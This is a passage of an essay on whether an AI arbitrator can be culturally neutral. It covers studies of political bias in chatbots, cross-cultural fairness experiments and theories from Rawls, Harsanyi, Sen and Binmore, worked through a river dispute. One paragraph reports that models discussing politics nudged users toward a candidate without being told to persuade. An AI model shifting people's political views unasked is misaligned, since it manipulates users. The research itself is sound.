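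The researchers call these targets subjective, and treating human rights as settled is a defensible choice. Still, a government that rejects one of the declaration's articles would call Claude's answers more neutral. The researchers had to decide which questions were open to debate before they could measure neutrality on them.

### Balanced approval

Reasonable pluralism does not determine which of the many possible two-sided answers a model should give. One way to choose is Stray's test of balanced approval, which looks for answers that every side approves of highly and equally.

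Stray objects to requiring that a model change nobody's mind, because good arguments sometimes change minds and the model would have to hide them from people, or even lie. In an experiment in early 2024, Yujin Potter and colleagues found that talking about politics with language models moved people up to two percentage points towards voting for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Developers could probably train this effect away, but whether a shift in opinion is a fault depends on how it came about, and Stray leaves that judgement to people on both sides of the issue.

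*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality mathematically. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

Invented scores for four answers on religious dress in schools show why the rule needs both parts:

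| Answer | Supporters of a ban | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the ban | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Argues against it | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Presents both cases | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Declining to answer produces no gap, but it is not on the frontier, because both sides prefer the answer that presents both cases. The other three responses are on the frontier, and presenting both cases produces the smallest gap among them.

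If wording can vary continuously, and some answers get more approval from one side while others get more from the other, exactly one point on the frontier gives both sides equal approval. Moving along the frontier raises one side's score only by lowering the other's, so the scores can be equal only once. In practice researchers can test only a handful of answers, so the way they measure balance may matter. If the two sides score one answer 0.60 and 0.65 and another 0.70 and 0.61, the first answer has the smaller gap, but the second has the higher minimum. Stray and colleagues tried several such measures and found that the choice made little difference to their results.

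### What 7,434 Americans approved

The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they picked one survey question to sort people into two sides. They also picked ten prompts per issue, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, that ranged from neutral to strongly slanted. Five models answered every prompt in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended by describing the trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants read four answers on different issues, without knowing which model had written them.

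Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
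| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and was best by the researchers' test on 12. The scores are average ratings on a scale where 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.68 indicates mild approval, not that 68% of people approved.

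Four of the five models' default answers pleased liberals more, and GPT's had the widest gap. But most models' defaults pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech. Grok's small average gap is misleading because its liberal lean on abortion and its conservative lean on deportation partly cancelled out. Its default answer was also on the frontier for only one issue in 20, since other answers usually pleased both sides more.

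Each side's approval fell by only 0.06 when it read the balanced answer instead of one that argued its own case. Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. The balanced answers gave both sides equal space, so Stray and colleagues attribute these large drops to people who objected to including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

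Participants also said whether each answer was fair. They found an answer that argued only their side about as fair as one that presented both, with ratings for the balanced answer no more than 2% lower on average. Responses to the five questions about approval, bias and fairness were all correlated, and the researchers conclude that the questions measured a single, ideologically motivated kind of approval. One person's rating is therefore not a reliable sign of fairness, so the test relies on requiring approval from people who disagree.

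### Objections to equal approval

People can approve of a claim that is false, so Stray and colleagues kept to disputes over values. They expect balanced approval to favour accuracy on factual questions too, because each side will object to the other's misleading arguments, but they have not tested this. There is reason to doubt it, since Community Notes never displayed some accurate notes during the Los Angeles mayoral election.

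Giving two sides equal weight may also preserve an injustice if one of them is much more powerful. Stray and colleagues take this criticism seriously, citing the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, but give three replies. The weaker side is often a minority, and requiring equal approval gives a minority more influence than its numbers would. Favouring one side would drive the other to a different source of information. And the sides often disagree about which of them is more powerful.

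The reply about minorities fails in the river case because the smaller province controls the water. The concern about driving people away is stronger for a chatbot, which its users can abandon, than for an arbitrator whose rulings bind both parties. Establishing who is powerful is difficult but sometimes possible. In the river case, a map shows which province the water reaches first.

### Bias that remains outside the measurement

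Careful design greatly reduced bias on the line that the researchers measured, between American liberals and conservatives. The gap between the two sides was 0.12 in GPT's default answers and 0.01 in its balanced answers. Someone who cared only about those two groups could reasonably say that the average bias had disappeared. The gain is real, but it depends on several choices that the evaluators made in advance.

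| Test | Country | Topics | Sides | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly United States | 150 | Opposing political perspectives | Claude |
| OpenAI | United States | 100 | Liberal and conservative | GPT-5 |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | United States | 30 | Democrats and Republicans | 10,007 Americans |
| Stray and colleagues | United States | 20 | For and against each policy | 7,434 Americans |

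The choice of country also affects which positions a test includes. The 2026 test's gun control question asked people to choose between stricter measures and broad rights under the US Second Amendment. A model that learned to satisfy both American sides might present private gun ownership as an open question of rights to people in a country where hardly anyone sees it that way. OpenAI reports early signs that its five kinds of bias are consistent across regions. This suggests that its checklist can be used in different countries, but French and American readers could still disagree about whether an answer covers the legitimate viewpoints.

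Even within one country, a single left-right scale misses many political differences. In Stray and colleagues' data, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main liberal-conservative division, and most participants took liberal positions on some issues and conservative positions on others. After auditing models for *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that evaluations on a single axis are insufficient. A model corrected to the midpoint between left and right could still favour, say, religious over secular views of the law.

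The audit also raises a problem with automated graders. The models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and they correctly identified far-left content 19.2% of the time but far-right content only 2.0% of the time. If developers relied on a grader that labeled neutral text as left-leaning, their corrections could push the model to the right of neutral while its scores improved with every round.

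Tests that swap the parties' names have a different weakness. They can expose a rule that depends on who the parties are, but not a standard of evidence that suits one party's way of life. If the land-dispute system accepts only written deeds, swapping the names in all 500 cases may change no ruling, while a community that keeps its history orally still loses nearly every time. To find this bias, the auditor would have to think of varying the form of the evidence, and an auditor from a society that relies on deeds might not.

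Designers can add countries, axes and kinds of evidence to their tests, and each addition may expose a bias they can correct. However, Anthropic observes that the more dimensions a test includes, the less likely any model is to count as even-handed. Some of the added requirements will also conflict. An answer that gives equal space to religious and secular views may have less room for left-wing and right-wing views, particularly under the 2026 study's 150-word limit.

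### From a fair description to a verdict

The balanced answers in the 2026 study followed an instruction not to take a side, but an arbitrator has to take one whenever it rules for one claim over another. People may approve of a text describing both positions on religious dress because it doesn't decide the schools' policy.

Answers that argued for the other side received average ratings of 0.47 from conservatives and 0.48 from liberals, which is the closest the data come to a losing party's reaction. A ruling that stated both cases well before deciding might do better than a one-sided essay. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 40% gave comments that praised its impartiality even where it conflicted with their own view, which is a hopeful sign. However, these people were paid a few dollars for their opinion of a short text and had nothing at stake, unlike a province that would lose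 water if it lost its case.

Researchers could test this by writing two rulings on the same dispute, with identical accounts of each side's case but opposite outcomes, then assigning them at random and asking the losers whether they would comply. If the balanced account made losers more willing to comply than a bare ruling did, Stray and colleagues' method would have a definite use in arbitration.

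Even then, balanced approval would govern only the part of the ruling that states the two cases, and not the choice between them.

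## What people in different societies count as fair

If people everywhere shared a standard for choosing between rival claims, a designer could use it without importing any single culture's values. Economists and psychologists have looked for such a standard mainly by asking people in different societies to divide the same small thing.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

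Students instead usually offer half. Their average offer is 40% to 45%, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains rules would also give each player half if both valued money alike.

To find out whether people in general behave like students, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *'Economic Man' in Cross-cultural Perspective*, took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. The 564 pairs played once, without knowing their partners, for at least a day's local wages. Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Refusals varied just as much:

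| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |

The same team had suggested in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001) that players asked themselves which familiar situation the game resembled. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au refused offers above half nearly as often as low ones. In their societies, accepting a large gift makes the recipient subordinate to the giver, who can call in the debt at any time. Lamalera's whalers hunt in crews of a dozen or more and must share their catch.

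How much people rely on markets and how much they gain by working with people outside the family together accounted for 68% of the variation in societies' average offers. The exact figure deserves little weight because the researchers ranked the societies on both features themselves and had few societies to compare. A player's age, sex and wealth did not predict offers.

Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the societies. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026) reports that experiments across societies still consistently fail to find the behaviour that self-interest predicts. Henrich and colleagues accept that fear of refusal could explain many of the high offers. But in three societies they also ran the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, and the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane still gave away 31%, 20% and 32% on average.

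### Children who refuse more than their share

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter set out food treats for both children, and one child could accept the division or refuse it, leaving both with nothing. Sometimes the deciding child would get one treat and the partner four, and sometimes the reverse.

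In all seven countries, children gave up their own treat to stop a partner from getting more. This began by age 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada, and by age 10 in Mexico. Only older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda refused a larger share than their partner's. The Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have passed on their own norms, though Blake and colleagues do not rule out other causes.

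Children in all seven groups refused one treat when their partner would get four. This is the less morally impressive behaviour, because they may have been objecting to unfairness or may just have disliked falling behind a rival. Refusing four treats because the partner would get one is harder to explain by rivalry, and children did this in only three of the countries. Those in the other four may still start to do so as adults.

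Later work suggests that children also object to unfairness when they are not the victims. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) studied 535 children aged 5 to 15 who could punish another child for sharing selfishly with someone else. Children in all six societies acted against unfair sharing, and some gave up rewards of their own to do it. Children in Canada and the United States punished more when they didn't have to give anything up, while those in Uganda punished selfishness more when they did. The researchers note in *Children across societies punish unfairness* that their results fit those of Bailey House and colleagues in other parts of the world, and that such replications are rare.

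### Rewards for work and for luck

Equal shares may seem unfair when one person has done more of the work. Schäfer, Haun and Tomasello (2015), in *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, had pairs of children fish for magnetic cubes, which earned each pair 12 sweets. They rigged the game so that one child caught nine cubes and the other three, then left the room while the children divided the sweets. The 155 children, aged 4 to 11, came from a German suburb, the Haiǁom of Namibia and the Samburu of Kenya. The Haiǁom live partly by gathering food and value equality highly. The Samburu are herders whose elders hold most of the wealth and make most decisions.

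In just over half of the German pairs, the child who had caught nine cubes got exactly nine sweets. Among the Haiǁom, that child usually got a little more than half, most often seven. The Samburu children often divided the sweets very unequally, but the more productive child got the larger share no more often than expected by chance. When the experimenter caught the cubes and handed them out, nine to one child and three to the other, the most common division of the sweets in all three groups was six each.

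Some of these differences may come from whether children can count. Jara-Ettinger, Gibson and colleagues (2015) found that Tsimane children in Bolivia who could count divided rewards by merit, while those who couldn't sometimes divided them by merit and sometimes equally. This might help explain why Haiǁom children gave the better fisher more, but not in exact proportion to the catch. It fits the Samburu results less well, since only one of 26 pairs divided the sweets equally after an unequal catch.

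The broadest evidence on merit comes from *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), in which more than 65,000 adults in 60 countries made real decisions about how to divide money between others. The researchers randomly varied whether luck or performance had determined who earned more. Across the world, people cared much more about this source of inequality than about whether redistribution was costly.

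People disagreed mainly about luck. Meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, libertarians accept both, and egalitarians accept neither. The meritocratic view was most common in the West, but the other two had substantial support in many countries. *Attitudes to inequality* (2022), an earlier review by the same team, found that richer countries are more meritocratic, as are richer people within each country. A standard based on merit may therefore favour the views of a class as well as those of a culture.

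This disagreement would affect the river case. The upstream province gets the water first because of geography, which is luck. A meritocrat would give the province no credit for its location but might give it some for building dams. A libertarian might see nothing wrong with the province keeping 60 units. An egalitarian would ignore both the location and the dams.

### Whom a driverless car should spare

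The Moral Machine, an online game, asked players whom a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Players broadly agreed on sparing people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, according to Dezeen's *MIT surveys two million people to set out ethical framework*.

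They agreed less on how strongly to hold these preferences, and the researchers used these differences to sort countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The preference for sparing the young, for example, was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The cluster names are only approximate. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* reports that Kenya and South Africa are in the Western cluster, and Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018) lists metropolitan France in the Southern one.

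Differences of degree matter to an algorithm. A rule that only had to prefer five lives to one could be the same in most countries, but a rule for choosing between one child and two pensioners would have to specify how much a child's life counts relative to a pensioner's, and the clusters differ on that. The players were volunteers who had come across a popular website, so even 40 million decisions may not represent their countries. Choosing whom to sacrifice is also a different task from judging who has the better claim to a river.

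### Choosing without knowing one's position

Self-interest could hide a standard of fairness that people share. Rawls proposed the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment meant to remove self-interest from the choice of principles of justice. People behind the veil choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) turned this thought experiment into an actual experiment with 2,508 people.

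Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

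In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off than people who knew their position. In the second study, their odds of choosing this were 2.6 times as high, so if half of those who knew their position chose it, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. In this group, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

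Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and these mentions predicted the choices much better than participants' politics or attitude to risk did. But the effect also appeared in the fourth study, in which participants knew that the rest of the group were computer programs, so it is harder to interpret the choice simply as concern for other people.

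In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil no longer had a statistically significant effect. The effect was large in the first study, which had about the same number of people, so a small sample probably doesn't fully explain the change. Words such as "disadvantaged" seem to account for some of the effect, and they may influence people differently when translated.

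Everyone in the first four studies lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers told PsyPost that earlier veil experiments were run in India, Sweden and the United States, and that they would like to see theirs repeated in a wide range of cultures (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023). Weidinger and colleagues describe the earlier results as considerably stable across cultures. But their own participants could choose between only two principles, and some earlier experiments found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total.

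### From small games to political conflicts

Henrich and colleagues respond to the objection that people might be generous only because the sums are small. They point out that stakes as high as three months' income have not substantially changed how people play the ultimatum game, and that some Americans refused $80 out of $400. Their response is weaker for the dictator game. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people gave away less as the stakes rose, and other experiments in which players who could take money from their partners often did.

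The games are also unfamiliar. Practice does not systematically change how people play, but it cannot ensure that people in different places think they are playing the same game. In interviews, Machiguenga players described the ultimatum game as fun, and responders attributed low offers to their bad luck in not being the proposer. Jiménez-Buedo argues that such games are useful for testing hypotheses but do not measure a society's norms. If so, an average offer of 26% does not mean that the Machiguenga consider 26% a fair share. They may not have thought fairness was at issue.

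Even a perfect measurement of how people share a windfall would miss much of what matters in a political dispute, because the parties rarely see what they are fighting over as a windfall. The upstream province has used its 60 units for years and may believe it has earned them. In the games, the experimenter has also already decided who the parties are and what they are dividing, and most players will never deal with their partners again.

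People may also judge fairness differently when they have something at stake. Chugunova and Luhan (2026), in *A matter of principle or a matter of money*, asked participants to rate the fairness of a redistribution of tokens, then told them how much real money the tokens were worth. Participants generally raised their ratings of schemes that turned out to earn them more, although the redistribution had not changed. People from two provinces could therefore share a standard of fairness in an experiment and still disagree about what it requires once they know how much water each province would get.

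### What agreement could establish

Researchers find most consistently that people rarely keep everything they could, that children come to object to getting less than a partner, and that an equal split is a popular way to divide what nobody has earned. Societies differ over whether to give up an advantage, how closely rewards should match work, and whether luck can justify a larger share. The game theorist Ken Binmore explains a pattern like this by proposing that all humans share a structure of fairness, while each culture sets its own standard for comparing one person's welfare with another's.

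A shared preference for equal division does not settle the river case, because it does not determine whether provinces or people should get equal shares.

Even complete agreement would not show that a standard was right. Players of the Moral Machine tended to spare people of higher social status. If every society shared that preference, a poor person hit by a self-driving car that followed it would still have good reason to call it unjust. Most societies once accepted slavery, and enslaved people had a legitimate complaint even where nobody in power opposed it. Weidinger and colleagues likewise say that evidence such as theirs can inform the choice of principles for AI but cannot conclusively settle it.

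However, agreement would answer the charge that an arbitrator was imposing a foreign culture's values, though someone would still have to argue that the shared principle was just. If people in both provinces already believed that nobody deserves more water for living upstream, neither province could call that principle foreign, and each might be more willing to accept a ruling based on it.

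## What a culture-independent notion of fairness would need

Surveys and experiments have not found a principle that people everywhere accept and that could also divide a river. Philosophers have approached the problem from the other end, by asking what a standard of fairness would have to be like if it belonged to no one culture. At a minimum, it would seem to need these properties:

1. It refers to no named group.
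2. It is symmetric: swapping the parties swaps their outcomes.
3. It states how much one party's gain counts against another's.
4. Each party could accept the reasons for it from its own standpoint.
5. It has enough content to produce a verdict.

### Names and swaps

A designer can check whether a rule depends on names by calling the two provinces A and B and seeing whether the rule still works. This catches crude favouritism but not much else. A rule that gives the water to whichever province has its capital above 800 metres passes this check, even if the designer chose that altitude to favour one province.

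Names can still appear in the facts. If the provinces signed a treaty, their names are in it, but the rule that parties must keep their treaties is general. However, even the ban on names excludes some beliefs. Suppose a community believes that its god gave the river to it alone. An arbitrator could turn this into a general rule that protects sacred places. That rule might save the community's shrine, but it would also protect every other community's shrines, and the believers could fairly say that this was not their claim.

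Symmetry can be written as an equation. Let *d* be a description of the dispute, *f* the rule that turns it into an outcome, and *s* the operation of swapping the two parties. The rule is symmetric if

*f*(*s*(*d*)) = *s*(*f*(*d*))

The upstream province has used 60 units, so it gets 60 under the rule of past use. If the downstream province had used 60 instead, it would get 60, so the rule passes.

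The equation produces a verdict only when the parties are identical in every relevant respect. Swapping them then changes nothing, so *s*(*d*) = *d*, and it follows that *f*(*d*) = *s*(*f*(*d*)). The outcome must also stay the same when the parties swap, so two provinces dividing water must get equal amounts. If they are fighting over something indivisible, such as a single shrine, the rule can't award it to either and must make them share it, give it to neither, or draw lots.

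Real parties are never identical, and someone has to decide which differences are relevant. A rule that gives all the water to the upstream province is symmetric, because the other province would get everything if the two traded places. Nash's rule and the three alternatives to it are also symmetric, yet they produced four different packages for the same two provinces.

### Comparisons and reasons

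Stating a rate of exchange between the parties' gains, as Braithwaite did, doesn't make the rate neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers who use game theory think that favouring one way of measuring people's preferences already builds moral judgements into the measurements. Measuring gains in litres of water instead of satisfaction doesn't avoid this, because it treats a litre on a golf course as equal to a litre in a kitchen. Requiring designers to state the rate therefore ensures only openness, since they could meet the requirement by publishing a rate that half the world would reject.

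The demand for acceptable reasons is much harder to meet. In a well-known version by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, people should live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The parties can accept the same principle for different reasons. If people in one province believe that God commands them to give water to the thirsty, and people in the other think that thirsty neighbours are dangerous, both could agree to guarantee everyone drinking water.

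Suppose the upstream province's beliefs allow it to accept any division that gives it at least 45 of the 100 units, and the downstream province's beliefs allow any that gives it at least 50. Both provinces can then accept any upstream share from 45 to 50, so their beliefs don't determine a single division. If the fishing villages join the dispute and can't accept less than 10 units, the three minimums add up to 105, and no division is acceptable to everyone.

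Adding another standpoint can never enlarge the set of outcomes acceptable from every standpoint, and that set would contain exactly one outcome only by luck. If it contains several or none, the arbitrator needs a further principle to choose, and at least one party may have no reason of its own to accept that principle. A designer can avoid this problem by relying only on very general principles. Nearly everyone agrees that like cases should be treated alike, for example, but that principle doesn't determine how much water each party to a dispute should get.

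### Rawls and Harsanyi behind the veil

The veil of ignorance is the most famous attempt to derive definite principles of fairness from impartiality alone. People behind the veil don't know which rules would favour them, so whatever they choose will be symmetric. The economist John Harsanyi used the idea in 1953, and Rawls made it the centre of *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, but they drew different principles from it.

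Suppose the provinces must choose between a large reservoir that would flood upstream farmland and a plan to share the river as it is. One million people live upstream and three million downstream. The numbers show how well a typical resident would live under each plan, on a scale that everyone accepts:

| Plan | Upstream resident | Downstream resident | Average | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
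| Reservoir | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 2 |
| Shared river | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5 |

Harsanyi assumed that a person behind the veil has the same chance of turning out to be anyone. That gives a 1/4 chance of living upstream and a 3/4 chance of living downstream, so a rational person would choose the reservoir, which has the higher average. Rawls's principle gives priority to the worst off, so it favours sharing the river.

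Rawls and Harsanyi differ over how to choose under uncertainty. Rawls denied that people behind the veil of ignorance have a basis for assigning probabilities, and thought that with so much at stake they should look at the worst position they might occupy. Harsanyi objected that someone who always judged choices by their worst outcome could never cross a street. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, sides with Harsanyi on this point and says Rawls would also have reached a utilitarian conclusion if he had not rejected orthodox decision theory.

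Rawls had another argument, which Binmore thinks he should have relied on more. People have to be able to keep an agreement after the veil lifts, and upstream farmers who have lost their land to the reservoir may be unable to. Harsanyi assumed that a "moral commitment" would hold them to it, and Rawls appealed to a "natural duty", but Binmore thinks neither was entitled to assume that something would enforce the agreement. If nobody can enforce it, whoever comes off worse will ask to go back behind the veil and choose again. Only a roughly equal arrangement would survive these requests, so Binmore reaches a conclusion close to Rawls's by a different route.

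If Binmore is right, the choice between the two principles depends on whether anyone can enforce a ruling as well as on what people value. A national court whose rulings the police enforce would have some reason to follow Harsanyi, provided its officials did not act in their own interests. An arbitrator between two sovereign states would have more reason to follow Rawls.

The veil of ignorance is weaker on the other requirements. People behind it have to compare what it would be like to be different people before they can choose, so it needs a standard for those comparisons from somewhere else. It also hides people's religions from them, and a believer may see no reason to obey rules that she would have chosen only if she had forgotten what God wants. A defender of Rawls can answer that she doesn't have to give up her faith, only to refrain from imposing it on people who might have imposed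 theirs on her. But this answer relies on her already thinking that other people's beliefs deserve the same protection as her own.

The veil also does not settle particular disputes directly. *Amartya Sen and idea of justice* (openDemocracy) explains that people in Rawls's theory choose only general principles behind the veil, and that these principles then guide the choice of institutions at a later "legislative stage".

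### Three children and a flute

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen doubts that impartial people would agree on one set of principles. He imagines three children who quarrel over a flute but agree on the facts: Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla spent months making it.

A utilitarian would probably favour Anne, who would enjoy the flute most, though Bob's poverty could make his gain larger than it looks. An economic egalitarian would give it to Bob. A libertarian would give it to Carla, and so would many Marxists, since both traditions have defended a right to the fruits of one's labour. Each child benefits from the argument he or she makes, but someone with nothing to gain could sincerely hold any of them, and all three could still be defended from behind a veil of ignorance.

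This disagreement is not obviously cultural, since utilitarians, egalitarians and libertarians often teach in the same philosophy department. Removing cultural bias from an arbitrator would therefore not settle who should get the flute.

Rawls later accepted part of this, writing in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that reasonable citizens will hold a family of political conceptions of justice, of which his own is only one. Sen replies that Rawls never explained how a society would choose its institutions if several sets of principles competed.

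Sen's own answer to the flute example may be the best. He argues that people can make a situation less unjust without knowing what perfect justice is. Knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí. People also can't just pick the option that most resembles the ideal. Someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than white is. Campaigners fought to abolish slavery without first agreeing on what a perfectly just society would be. *3 enfants 1 flute* (Gilardone, 2019) similarly reads the example as an argument for partial agreements that people reach by comparing their reasons in public.

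Suppose a fourth child, Dan, has plenty of toys, can't play the flute and had no part in making it. Giving him the flute would be worse by all three standards, so the arbitrator can rule him out without choosing among them. Sen also finds condemnation of gross injustice well outside the modern West. Early Indian legal theorists used the word *matsyanyaya*, "justice in the world of fish", for a world in which the big devour the small, and they thought preventing it was an essential part of justice.

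This is probably the most promising way to find a standard that doesn't belong to any one culture, and it suits a court that can strike down outrageous settlements. It is less useful to an arbitrator who has to decide whether Anne, Bob or Carla gets the flute.

### One structure, many exchange rates

Binmore thinks all humans share a structure of fairness that resembles the veil of ignorance. He compares it to the common structure underlying the world's languages. But in his account, the standard of interpersonal comparison varies between cultures.

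Binmore's account begins with food sharing. A vampire bat is likely to die after about sixty hours without blood, and bats that have fed share blood with hungry roostmates that have helped them before. Early humans could insure one another against hunger in the same way. Two foragers who agree in advance how to share don't know which of them will come home with nothing, so each has to consider both positions. Binmore suggests that people later extended this habit from imagining themselves unlucky to imagining themselves as someone else, which is what the veil requires.

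To compare the two positions, people need to know how much each person's gain counts. Binmore thinks they learn this by unconsciously imitating those they admire. Where nobody enforces agreements, the resulting norm divides the gains in proportion to each person's "social index". For example, two people dividing 12 units get 6 each if their society gives them equal indices, or 8 and 4 if it gives one of them twice the index of the other.

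A designer could program in the common structure and let each society supply its own indices. That would work within a society, but the two provinces may come from societies with different indices, and the arbitrator would then need a way to choose between 6 and 8. In Binmore's full theory, the parties settle such differences by bargaining. He also expects each society's indices to reflect who holds power in it. An arbitrator that used a caste society's indices would therefore respect the local culture but disadvantage the lower castes.

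Binmore limits the theory to small problems, such as whose turn it is to wash the dishes, and says that the sense of fairness did not evolve for the problems of a nation state. His main evidence of a shared pattern comes from hunter-gatherer societies, which share food very equally. He suspects that nobody would find universal principles behind the societies that arose after the invention of farming.

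The theory predicts that need, effort, ability and status each shift fair shares in the same direction in every well-established society, even if the amounts differ. The Samburu children don't fit this prediction well, because their divisions of sweets did not follow merit. But they were playing an unfamiliar game, and Binmore's claim is about norms that people use successfully every day.

The economist Robert Sugden, whose comments appear with Binmore's lecture, accepts that morality evolved but doubts that it evolved into anything like the veil. He considers two drivers who meet at a crossroads, one going straight and the other turning across the first one's path. On Binmore's account, each driver would have to reconstruct a bargain between people who don't know which car they are in. In Sugden's experience, whoever reaches the junction first goes first. Drivers follow this convention because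 they expect others to follow it, and they resent people who break it because breaking it harms those who relied on it. The convention probably spread because it is easy to learn and to apply elsewhere.

Binmore answered that he and Sugden largely agree about how norms evolve, but fairness norms are special because Rawls and Harsanyi noticed something real about how people use them. He conceded that his method is speculative.

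Work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms gives Sugden's side some support. In one of his models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, pairs of agents repeatedly claim a third, a half or two-thirds of a good. They get what they claim if their claims add up to no more than the whole, and nothing otherwise. Strategies that earn more become more common. Suppose a sixth of the population claims a third, a third claims a half, and half claims two-thirds. The greedy agents succeed only against the most modest ones, so they earn 1/6 × 2/3, or about 0.11 on average. Those who claim half earn 0.25, and the most modest always earn 0.33. The greedy become rarer, and once they make up less than a third of the population, claiming half pays better than claiming a third. Eventually everyone claims half. Most starting populations end this way.

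Equal division could therefore be common around the world without anyone having reasoned about justice. This would explain why the principle is familiar in so many places, but not why anyone ought to follow it. The model is also of little help with the river, because its agents have identical claims, unlike the provinces.

### Hearing the other side

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire gave up the search for a shared principle of distribution. In *Justice Is Conflict*, he argued that people will always disagree about what is good and who deserves what, and that the only part of justice they can expect to share is procedural. Its core is the legal maxim *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Hampshire thought that anyone could see the point of this rule, because people already weigh opposing considerations in their own minds when they make a difficult decision.

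The duty names no group and is symmetric. It doesn't require comparing one party's gain with another's, and parties with very different beliefs could accept it. But it doesn't determine what an arbitrator should decide after the hearing. An arbitrator that listened carefully to both provinces could award the upstream province 25 units or 60.

Hampshire's principle still rules out some procedures, including the land-dispute system that accepts only written deeds. A community that lost its case under that system could demand a new hearing without first proving that it owned the land. Critics can object that societies disagree about who may speak and what counts as a hearing. Some prefer open argument before a judge, while in others elders look for a settlement in private. Hampshire accepted that the institutions vary. A society that refuses to let women testify is harder to accommodate, because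 this custom is part of its culture but denies one side a hearing. The custom violates Hampshire's principle, so the principle is not neutral between all cultures, although the silenced women might not regard the principle as foreign.

### Falling back on prudence

The philosopher Michael Moehler tries to settle disputes without any shared morality. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, examine his theory, which has two levels. People who share moral ideals should settle their disputes by those ideals. Moehler falls back on what is prudent for each side when they share no moral ideals, no third party can settle the matter by appealing to morality, and both sides are ready to use violence.

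Moehler's principle has two parts. Each party first gets enough to meet its basic needs, if there is enough for everyone. The parties then divide what remains according to their bargaining power. Suppose a war would leave the upstream province with 50 units of water and the downstream province with 10, and destroy the works that carry the other 40. If both value every unit equally, Nash's rule gives each province half of the 40 units they save by avoiding war, so upstream gets 70 and downstream gets 30. Now suppose the downstream province needs 35 units to meet its basic needs. Moehler's principle then starts the division from 50 and 35 and splits the remaining 15 equally, so the provinces get 57.5 and 42.5.

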